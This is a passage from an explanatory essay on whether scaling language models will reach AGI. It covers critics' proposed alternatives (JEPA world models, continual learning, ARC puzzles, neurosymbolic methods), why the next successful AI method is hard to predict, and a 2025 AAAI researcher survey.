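LeCun's remedy is a world model, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Video generators also predict what happens next, but they have to produce every pixel, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed in 2022, leaves out such details by predicting an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises part of a scene.

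Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model in this way on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun was one of the group, which worked mainly at Meta. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program cuts a short clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into embeddings.
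3. Another network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts an embedding for each missing block.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the target embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

In symbols, training minimises

‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖

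- x is the clip with blocks missing, and y is the complete clip.
- m gives the positions of the missing blocks.
- E is the encoder, E′ is its slowly changing copy, and P is the predictor.
- The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

This objective has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same embedding and the prediction error is zero. V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by making E′ a running average of the encoder's past versions and never adjusting E′ directly to reduce the error. A newer version, which *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) applies to robot planning, replaces E′ with a loss penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out.

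A model trained like this has only watched. To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm moved. The new predictor takes the current camera picture and a proposed movement and predicts the embedding of the next picture. The program can then search for a good movement:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, and the encoder turns it into an embedding.
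2. The program draws 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor works out which embedding each movement would lead to.
4. The program keeps the movements that come closest to the goal, draws new ones like them, and refines the choice ten times.
5. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search begins again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements. Octo had learned from over a million recordings, while the new predictor had learned from 23,000.

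| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Twenty attempts is a small sample, but most of the gaps are large. The group also tried planning with Cosmos, a diffusion-based video generator. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place tasks.

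The tasks were still simple, and for pick-and-place, people had to supply photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. The researchers also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With 100 possible movements at each step, there are 10,000 plans of two steps and 10 billion plans of five.

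V-JEPA 2 departs less from current methods than LeCun's language suggests. Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", the encoder and predictor are both transformers, and the main change is to the training objective. Scaling also improved the encoder. Training on eleven times as many videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, tripling the model's size added 1.5 and training for longer added 0.8. The million hours of training video is about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so a shortage of video cannot fully explain the gap between the model and the child.

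*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the objective itself. It compares four video encoders of the same size: two versions of V-JEPA, a model that learned to reconstruct pixels, and VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching videos to text. When the researchers hid much of each video, the newer V-JEPA still named the action correctly 46.1% of the time, while VideoPrism managed 2.7%. They then gave each encoder the same kind of predictor and planner in a simulated manipulation task, and only the V-JEPA encoders succeeded almost every time. The older V-JEPA, trained on about a tenth as much data as the newer one, had nearly the same strengths in the recognition tests. This suggests that the objective mattered more than the amount of data, although the comparison is imperfect because the rival encoders were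 trained on different data.

LeCun has also helped to show how fragile such models are. He and other researchers built *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a shared set of tests for world models. One JEPA model, LeWorldModel, succeeded 94% of the time at pushing a simulated block into place when the trials resembled its training data. In a separate set of trials, it succeeded 50.8% of the time, but this fell to 12% when the colour of the pushing object changed and to 6% when the background colour changed. Maes and colleagues suggest that progress may need both new architectures and "systematic scaling". A later variant, *Flow-JEPA* (2026), kept working under visual noise that made LeWorldModel fail.

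LeCun and two colleagues have proved a theorem that may explain part of the fragility. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), a version of JEPA can recover the real variables behind a picture, such as position and speed, if those variables follow a bell curve and the training data cover the possibilities evenly. The group tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the data covered those angles evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, which is how most robots collect data.

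People who expect scaling to suffice can reply that AGI does not require dexterity. A system could match people at most cognitive tasks and still handle objects badly, and language models already write programs and prove theorems without a JEPA. Companies can also scale the approach LeCun rejects. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans in 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", and says language models could reach AGI before any alternative is ready. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but its chief executive said it could not release a product within months like a typical start-up because the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

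### Learning during use

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters.

Sutton considers this a basic defect. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep correcting. They call this the "big world hypothesis", and they reject synthetic data as "a big mistake" because of it. Sutton credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

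The two have founded Oak Lab in Toronto. They eventually aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, makes the related complaint that a model has no good way "to update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had one form of this problem in training, because it learned nothing from a question when all its attempts failed.

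Continuing to train an ordinary network after its release can cause two problems. New training can overwrite the parameters that older skills depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can also become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, demonstrated loss of plasticity by turning two standard collections of images into long sequences of tasks. It occurred with many architectures and training rules. The group, which included Sutton, proposed a small change to ordinary training called continual backpropagation:

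1. The network learns from an example in the usual way.
2. The program updates a score for how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network.
3. It resets a very small share of the least useful units and gives them new random incoming connections.
4. It sets their outgoing connections to zero, so that the new units do not immediately disturb the network's output.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the program resets an average of 1 in 10,000 after each example, it resets one unit every ten examples, or 100,000 over a million examples. The network therefore always has some fresh units, as it did at the start of training. In the experiments, this appeared to preserve the network's ability to learn indefinitely. Penalising large parameters while adding small random changes also eased the problem considerably.

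Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The published experiments mainly concern the other problem, loss of plasticity. Resetting little-used units may protect heavily used ones, but it could also erase an important skill that is rarely needed. The method's success in image-recognition networks also doesn't show that it would work in a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

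*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) suggests that there is a deeper trade-off. It gives evidence that purely linear networks, in which each unit only computes a weighted sum, do not lose plasticity. But stacking linear layers adds nothing to what a network can represent. If W₁ and W₂ are the connection strengths of two layers and x is the input, then

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

so a single layer could do the same job. A useful network needs some non-linear steps, and the paper's hypothesis is that too many of them cost it the ability to keep learning.

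Other methods let a model change during use but limit the change. Test-time training adjusts a model for one task. Given three solved examples of a puzzle, a program might create hundreds of variants by rotating and recolouring them, train a copy of the model on these, and then produce an answer. It usually discards the copy, so skills do not build up from one task to the next. Nested learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, updates some parts of a network very often and others rarely, so the slow parts can hold older knowledge. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a similar step for world models, which LeCun helped to develop. The model adapts while it plans if, for example, the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected.

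One reply is that a model can learn from its context without changing any parameters. At Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 tokens a minute, a person thinks about 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, so a million-token context could hold about four weeks of work. A working year would need about 12 million tokens. Models can also keep notes in files, and developers can train a new version every few months. These methods may be enough for many jobs, but a year of practice also gives a person skill that a searchable record of the year would not.

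Tworek's company, Core Automation, aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It has not yet achieved these aims. If it does, that would count against the broad version of the scaling view but fit the general version in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, because Tworek still wants methods that can use more compute.

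### Generalising from few examples

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, mainly complains that models generalise much worse than people do. He helped to start the rush to large networks in 2012, but he now thinks progress depends on research again. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and Transformer quotes him as saying "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This division is too neat, because diffusion transformers and reasoning models both arrived during his age of scaling.

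Driving illustrates the gap between how much practice people and machines need. A writer for Transformer passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as much, plus billions of miles in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a learner driver has had years of practice at seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped for both, and Waymo's system must handle rare events that most drivers never meet. Even allowing for these differences, much of the gap remains unexplained.

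Chollet defines intelligence as how quickly a system picks up new skills from little experience. By this definition, a high score after vast amounts of practice is weak evidence of intelligence. He blames the industry's focus on language models for delaying AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discusses his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

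Chollet's remedy combines neural networks with a search through small programs. Suppose a puzzle shows three grids of coloured squares, each with its solution. A network predicts what sort of rule might apply, such as "find the largest shape and reflect it". The search generates exact programs for that sort of rule, runs each on the three examples, and rejects any that produces a wrong grid. A program that gets all three right is a good candidate for solving the next grid.

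Puzzles of this kind make up ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, which uses turn-based games without instructions instead. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a series of moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also lists memory among the abilities the format requires. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people, who can solve all the games. The games are therefore also a small test of what LeCun and Sutton say is missing.

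### How the ARC results bear on the critics

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% by July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's page on that model. The later ARC-AGI-2 score comes from OpenAI's own table of September 2026. The final ARC-AGI-3 score, for GPT-6 Astra, comes from the foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from September.

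| Test | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Below 20% until 2024 | 97.5% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% in May 2025 | 95.0% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% in March 2026 | 30.16% in July 2026, 62.7% in September 2026 |

It was wrong to conclude from the early scores that systems built on language models could not solve unfamiliar puzzles. Progress on the third test also came quickly, although that test requires the player to explore and plan in worlds it has never seen.

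The early scores were weak evidence from the start. The foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so it selects tasks that current systems fail. A low score at launch shows that the designers succeeded, but not whether systems fail because of a basic barrier or a gap that the next year's models will close.

But the results do not show that scaling alone was enough, because developers also changed their methods. The best systems in the 2025 competition proposed a solution, checked it, used the feedback to revise it, and repeated this until they had a stable answer. Reasoning models also arrived during these years. Nobody got 95% by enlarging a model that had failed and changing nothing else. The scores therefore give little support to the strict version of the scaling view, but a good deal to the broad version, because it allows for reinforcement learning, test-time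 compute and tools.

Compute limits still made a large difference. Contestants worked under strict limits that do not apply to the companies' models. The best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and the 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. This fits Chollet's view that ability and efficiency are different, although methods also improved between the competitions and the later scores.

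GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its moves and manages its record of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of 37 percentage points can't have come from a bigger model or more training.

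*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts any change to a game's description, or the removal of its images, as a new environment, and compares agents only under identical conditions. By that rule, the 62.7% score is the one to compare with other companies' scores. The 99.9% score still supports the reply to Sutton that well-managed context can partly replace learning during use, at least in short games. It also weakens the claim that size is what matters.

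Chollet can still say that a model able to master a game in a few moves first needed trillions of tokens of training, which ARC scores do not account for. If AGI means matching people's performance, the amount of training matters only if it becomes unaffordable. But Chollet thinks intelligence means efficient learning, and by that definition models could pass every ARC test and still fall far short of intelligence. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

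### Explicit symbols and rules

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that apply to every case. One of his examples uses a very simple rule, copying the input. A simple network is trained to reproduce binary numbers, with one input unit for each digit. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010, 0100 and 0110, so the last digit is always 0. When the input is 0111, the network tends to answer 0110, while a person copies it correctly.

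The reason lies in how training adjusts a connection. The change is

Δw = −η × δ × x

where w is the connection's strength, η is the learning rate, δ measures how the error responds to the receiving unit, and x is the value of the input unit. For the last digit, x is 0 in every training example, so Δw is always 0. The network never learns to use that input. A symbolic program would contain a variable and the rule f(x) = x, which works for any number.

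A bigger network of the same design would also fail, however many even numbers it saw, because x would still be 0. A network that applies the same parameters to every digit can succeed, because it can learn to copy from the digits that vary and then copy the last one too. Transformers share parameters across positions in this way. The example therefore supports people who stress new methods, but the solution is a better neural architecture rather than the symbolic program that Marcus wants.

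His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with a program that handles symbols by exact rules. The network suggests promising steps, and the symbolic program carries them out or rejects them. Google DeepMind used this approach at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its systems wrote proofs in a formal language that a program could check, and reached silver-medal standard. A year later, a version of its Gemini language model reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language.

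The second result counts against the claim that a system needs separate symbolic machinery to reason at that level. De Freitas had predicted this in 2022, when he told Marcus that large networks would learn to handle symbols without help. But symbolic programs are still in use. Language models now write and run code, and many of the mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list for 2026 come with proofs checked by programs that strictly follow explicit rules.

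Both camps can claim such systems. Marcus can point out that their reliability comes from exact rules, and defenders of the broad version can answer that their view always included tools and that nobody built symbols into the network. They still disagree about whether a network can become reliable without outside checks. The Decoder mentions work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models broke down on problems unlike those in their training. If such failures continue in areas where no program can check the answer, such as business strategy or most scientific judgement, Marcus will have a stronger case than he now has in mathematics.

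### Hassabis and the middle position

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts about even odds on scaling alone being enough. If it isn't, "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs before we'll get to AGI," he said on a podcast in January 2026 (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2026, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*). The candidates he named were continual learning, better memory, longer or more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. On memory, he advised, "don't store everything, just store the important things", as the brain does. He later estimated that AGI would arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year.

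Hassabis's list overlaps heavily with those of the critics. Continual learning is Sutton's main demand, and LeCun also wants lasting memory and planning. But Hassabis expects to add these abilities to something like today's models, while LeCun and Sutton think the industry has built on the wrong foundation. People who expect further inventions can still spend heavily on scale, as OpenAI does under Sam Altman, who also expects a new architecture.

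This position is sensible but hard to test. Context windows usually grow gradually, through changes such as the hybrid layers described in the previous section, and nobody has said how large an improvement must be to count as a breakthrough. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% worked by managing context better, which is on Hassabis's list. A defender of the broad version could call that ordinary engineering, while Hassabis could call it part of the missing memory.

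## Why is the next successful method hard to pick out in advance?

Critics of today's language models have proposed many replacements, including world models that predict embeddings, networks that keep learning during use, and text diffusion. Training every candidate at full scale would show which is best, but the largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers therefore test most ideas in small models and guess how well those ideas would work in large ones.

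### Small tests can rank methods wrongly

Suppose that a laboratory compares an established method, A, with a new method, B. At some base amount of compute, A has a reducible loss of 1.00 and B has one of 1.10. B looks 10% worse, but it improves slightly faster with scale. If x is compute as a multiple of the base amount, the two losses are

A: 1.00 × x^−0.050

B: 1.10 × x^−0.060

B catches up when x^0.010 = 1.10. Raising both sides to the power 100 gives x = 1.10^100, or about 14,000.

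| Compute (multiple of base) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 14,000 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.48 |

At a million times the base compute, A would need 2.4 times as much compute as B to reach the same loss, but a laboratory that dropped B after the first test would never find this out.

The laboratory could try to extrapolate, but it would need very precise exponents. If the estimated difference between them could be off by 0.005 either way, the true difference could be as large as 0.015 or as small as 0.005. The crossing would come at about 600 times the base compute in the first case and about 190 million times in the second. If the base run costs $1,000 and cost rises in proportion to compute, the run at which B starts to win could cost anywhere from about $600,000 to about $190 billion.

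An error of that size is easy to make. If the laboratory measures both methods at two sizes a hundredfold apart, and each of the four losses is off by about 1%, the typical error in the difference is about 0.004, and any mistake about the floor adds to it. The LSTM and transformer curves that Gundlach's group measured differ in slope in the same way, though there the better architecture was already ahead in the small tests.

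Many proposed improvements don't help in somebody else's codebase, even when tested at only one model size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in one Google codebase, using a transformer with 223 million parameters and the same training settings for nearly every version. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped mostly either were minor changes (such as a new activation function), made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase.

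Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the rebuilt versions. Six replied, and all confirmed that the versions were correct. The group also tried 25 new configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Early in training, its original configuration had a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard transformer. Only two of the new configurations lowered its loss, and the better one reached 2.27. The group concluded that many gains probably depend on details of the original program or task, and argued that a useful improvement should not need special tuning. That is reasonable for a small change, but an unusual architecture may need different settings from the standard transformer, which researchers had been tuning for years.

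In their results, one modification even overtook the standard transformer within the length of ordinary training. This modification, mixture of softmaxes, combines several probability distributions to predict a token. In runs that stopped after an eighth of the usual training, it had a higher loss than the standard transformer (2.227 against 2.182). By the end of full training it had a lower loss (1.821 against 1.838), although it used almost 50% more computation. Another modification, transparent attention, matched the standard transformer in the short runs but was clearly behind at the end.

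An overlapping group at Google then varied model size in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Two of the alternatives show how differently architectures can respond to scale: the Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, and the Performer, which uses a form of linear attention.

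| Size | Loss of standard transformer | Loss of Evolved Transformer | Loss of Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| Extra large | 1.49 | 1.55 | Not listed |

The Evolved Transformer did slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size and worse at every other, although the two designs never had exactly the same number of parameters. From base to large, the standard transformer's loss fell by about 8% and the Performer's by about 3%. Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved fastest with scale, even where a rival had a lower loss. So rankings changed with scale, but mostly in favour of the architecture already in wide use.

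Mixture of experts and linear attention both did poorly in the study, but mixture of experts is now common in leading models and linear attention has returned in hybrids. The study's largest mixture-of-experts model, with 29.6 billion parameters, had a higher loss than a version with 3.9 billion. The researchers suspected that they had scaled it badly and told readers to take the result "with a pinch of salt". A disappointing result at large scale can therefore mean that nobody has yet learned how to scale the method or what to combine it with.

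Newer ideas have done no better. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 later changes to the transformer. (They count 20 because they include the unmodified version.) Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and was evaluated on twelve standard tests. The researchers trained the unmodified transformer three times to see how much the average score varied by chance.

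Only two changes convincingly beat the baseline after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, broke down in training in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, gives no attention to tokens that would otherwise get less than an equal share, and it raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters by 0.9 percentage points. A combination of two changes ranked first at 3 billion parameters, although its gain at 1.2 billion could have been luck.

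The choice of measure also matters. A transformer that replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler function had a loss only 2.4% higher than the unmodified version, but its average test score was 16 points lower. A laboratory that looked only at loss would have thought the two nearly equal.

Strong evidence shows that small tests can mislead, at least for architectures, but they are still good at weeding out bad ideas. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, all nine changes that finished training at the larger size still helped or hurt as they had at the smaller one, though the larger models were only two and a half times the size. Small tests are much worse at ranking ideas of similar merit, or at judging a method that needs a capable model to work at all. DeepSeek's training loop, for example, would have looked almost useless on a much weaker model, because that model would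 hardly ever have answered correctly.

### Few ideas get a full-scale test

Even a large company can scale up only a few of its ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, helps decide which ones get compute and has had to rank 300 internal projects, according to the Core Memory podcast episode *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Suppose that one of 300 projects contains the next big method. Small tests place it among the best 30 but cannot rank those 30, and the company can scale up only five. The chance that the five include the right one is one in six.

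Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, thinks nobody has replaced the transformer because alternatives are so difficult to try. In the interview that 许 published, he says that the code for a new architecture used to be very hard to write. After a small success, a researcher still needed a team and permission to use a lot of compute. Tworek expects AI coding agents to change this, and gives the example of cutting an experiment from a month to a day. Agents can reduce the programming work, but a full-scale run still needs the same compute.

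Tworek describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which an idea needs results to get compute and compute to get results. OpenAI's chief scientist provided the processors for reinforcement learning on language models based on only a faint sign that the approach might work. To predict reasoning models, an outsider would have had to foresee that decision as well as the technical result.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek also blames the way large companies work. He says that the major laboratories all refine the same transformer technology, and that they have to keep showing strong results to hold on to users and justify their spending on processors. Their organisation charts make it hard for teams to collaborate on anything unusual, and very high pay discourages researchers from risking their jobs on ideas that are unlikely to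 work.

His account fits the aims of his own company. Most ideas never get a full-scale test, but it is much less certain that a better method is among them, since the large laboratories may have rejected most alternatives for good reasons.

### Ideas have to suit the chips

A method also has to run efficiently on the chips and software that people have, so a good idea can look like a failure until the right machines exist. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

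Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as a transformer, but its steps must run one after another, so the chip performs only a fifth as many operations per second. Training then takes two and a half times as long, despite requiring less computation. The LSTM had a similar problem on graphics processors.

Software can have the same effect. Narang and colleagues tested product key memory, which looks up a few entries in a large learned table for each token. It reached a lower loss than the standard transformer (1.798 against 1.838) but trained at a fourteenth of the speed. In theory it needs only slightly more operations, but their program ran them inefficiently. A company choosing from those measurements would have rejected it. The group also found that successful modifications often came from the program they were using, which looks like a small software lottery.

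*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead the industry to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. But chips probably explain little of text diffusion's trouble. Its main weakness is the amount of arithmetic needed for training, which a faster chip would not reduce.

Hooker expects specialised chips to make unusual research increasingly expensive. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can counter this by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. But this takes years, and a company is unlikely to design a chip around a method that has never succeeded at scale.

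The hardware lottery makes it somewhat easier to guess which method companies will adopt next, though it makes the method that is best in principle harder to find. A forecaster can check whether a method splits into many calculations that run at the same time, and can lower its odds for the next few years if it does not.

### Laboratories keep methods secret

Google published the transformer in 2017 in enough detail for others to build one, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's architecture, size and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

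Secrecy directly hindered forecasts of reasoning models. Outsiders knew the code names for OpenAI's approach, Q* and Strawberry, but they had no working recipe until DeepSeek published one about four months after OpenAI announced o1. The secrecy was brief, but it covered the period when a forecast would have been most useful.

Failures probably stay hidden for longer than successes. A company that spends millions learning that an architecture does not scale has little reason to save its rivals the same expense. Outsiders therefore can't tell an untried idea from one that several companies have tried and dropped. They also can't work out how often promising ideas fail at full scale, which is the most useful number for judging the next idea.

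Secrecy explains only part of the difficulty, because insiders make mistakes too. According to The Decoder, Tworek originally thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but he now thinks that AGI also requires continual learning and the ability to perceive more than text. Researchers can also overlook a good method after it is published. Diffusion models were published in 2015, yet image researchers spent most of the next six years improving GANs.

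### Successful ideas are often old

Many winning methods spent years in print before they worked well enough to matter.

| Idea | In print by | Place in leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training networks by backpropagation | 1986 | Image recognition from 2012 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Common in large language models by 2024–25 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | Ahead in image generation from 2021 |
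| Linear attention | 2020 | Part of hybrid models in 2025–26 |

The table leaves out all the equally old ideas that came to nothing, so it is not evidence that a careful reader could have picked out the successful ones early. Suppose that old papers contain 1,000 ideas and that five of them will one day transform the field. An old idea chosen at random then has only a 0.5% chance of being one of the five. Nobody can safely shorten the list by crossing out ideas that have failed so far, because in 2010 that would have ruled out deep networks.

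Tworek recalls that early in 2019 Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, told a staff meeting that the way to AGI was to train a huge generative model on all the data they could get and then train it with reinforcement learning. Companies now build reasoning models in roughly that order. But we know about this forecast because it came true and a colleague remembered it. People at the same company presumably made other confident forecasts that nobody repeats in interviews.

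Sutskever's plan also left out most of what made the method work, such as where the rewards should come from. OpenAI had the right general direction for about five years before it announced o1.

Hindsight makes the last successful method look more obvious than it was, so stories about early believers are weak evidence that anyone can identify the next one. Still, the age of past successful methods suggests that the next important one may already have been published, in which case a long enough list of candidates would include it.

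### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could do so would already have made the discovery.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

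Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second step in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. In describing the wheel, the forecaster has invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

The transformer would have been hard to predict in 2016. A forecaster who explained exactly how a network could process text with attention alone would have been describing the invention a year early. Without that explanation, the forecaster could only have said that something would replace the LSTM.

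Popper's argument is sound if predicting a discovery means stating its content in full. But forecasters usually need only a probability, which they can estimate without knowing the result. Attention had been part of translation programs since 2014, so someone in 2016 could have given it a 20% chance of replacing recurrence within three years. Similarly, a drug company can give a new medicine a 10% chance of passing its trials before anyone knows whether it works.

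Forecasters can apply the same approach to present candidates. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that the best language model of 2030 will still use full attention in most layers, 30% that it will be a hybrid in which most layers need less computation, and 5% that it will generate text by diffusion using neither layout. The remaining 15% would cover everything else, including designs not yet described. Under Popper's argument, the forecaster cannot divide the undescribed designs' share of that 15% among specific designs, but can still estimate the size of that share.

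Some possible methods fall between a known candidate and an unknown invention. For example, "a model that learns during use without losing earlier skills" describes what a method should do but not how. Hassabis's list of possible breakthroughs consists largely of such descriptions. A forecaster can give odds that someone will meet one of these descriptions by a certain year, but can't include the working design in the forecast, for the reason Popper gave.

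The argument sets a firm but narrow limit. It would apply even if every laboratory published everything and had unlimited compute. It does not apply to most candidates in the present dispute, because researchers have already described them and often built small versions. The uncertainty about those candidates comes from misleading tests, scarce compute and missing information. Only the record of past forecasts can show whether people can give them useful odds of success.

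## How accurate have forecasts about AI methods been?

Few forecasts about AI methods come with a date, a probability and a clear test, so there is little evidence of how accurate they have been. Nobody can yet score the best-known survey or the best-known bet. Some individuals made predictions long enough ago to check, but people mostly remember the striking ones. Controlled studies count every forecast, but they cover much narrower questions than what will follow the transformer.

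### A survey of researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. 53% were in North America.

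Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* reported that 76% of respondents said "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the same figure as a judgment about large language models, made by 76% of all 475 respondents.

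Scaling up "current AI approaches" is different from scaling up language models. Current approaches can include reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning, so a respondent who read the phrase that way was rejecting the broad version of the scaling-only view. Scaling up language models sounds closer to the strict version, which many supporters of the broad version also reject. Two respondents could therefore have given the same answer while disagreeing about most of the dispute.

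The 76% probably doesn't cover all 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the share for the AGI theme was in that range, about 150 to 260 people answered, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 of them. AAAI warned about self-selection in the theme on AI with a physical body. The same caution applies to the AGI theme, since people with strong views on AGI were presumably more likely to choose it.

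The answer is a forecast with no deadline, and it could turn out wrong only if an AGI is built and people agree that scaling produced it. For now, it is evidence of what this group believed in early 2025.

AAAI also asked a question that came closer to naming a method. It asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques an AI system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered (about 160 people) said at least half. A few months later, Gemini produced gold-medal olympiad proofs in ordinary language, which is some evidence against the majority's view. But nobody has said how to measure the share, so a language model that writes a short program and runs it might count as 5% symbolic or 50%.

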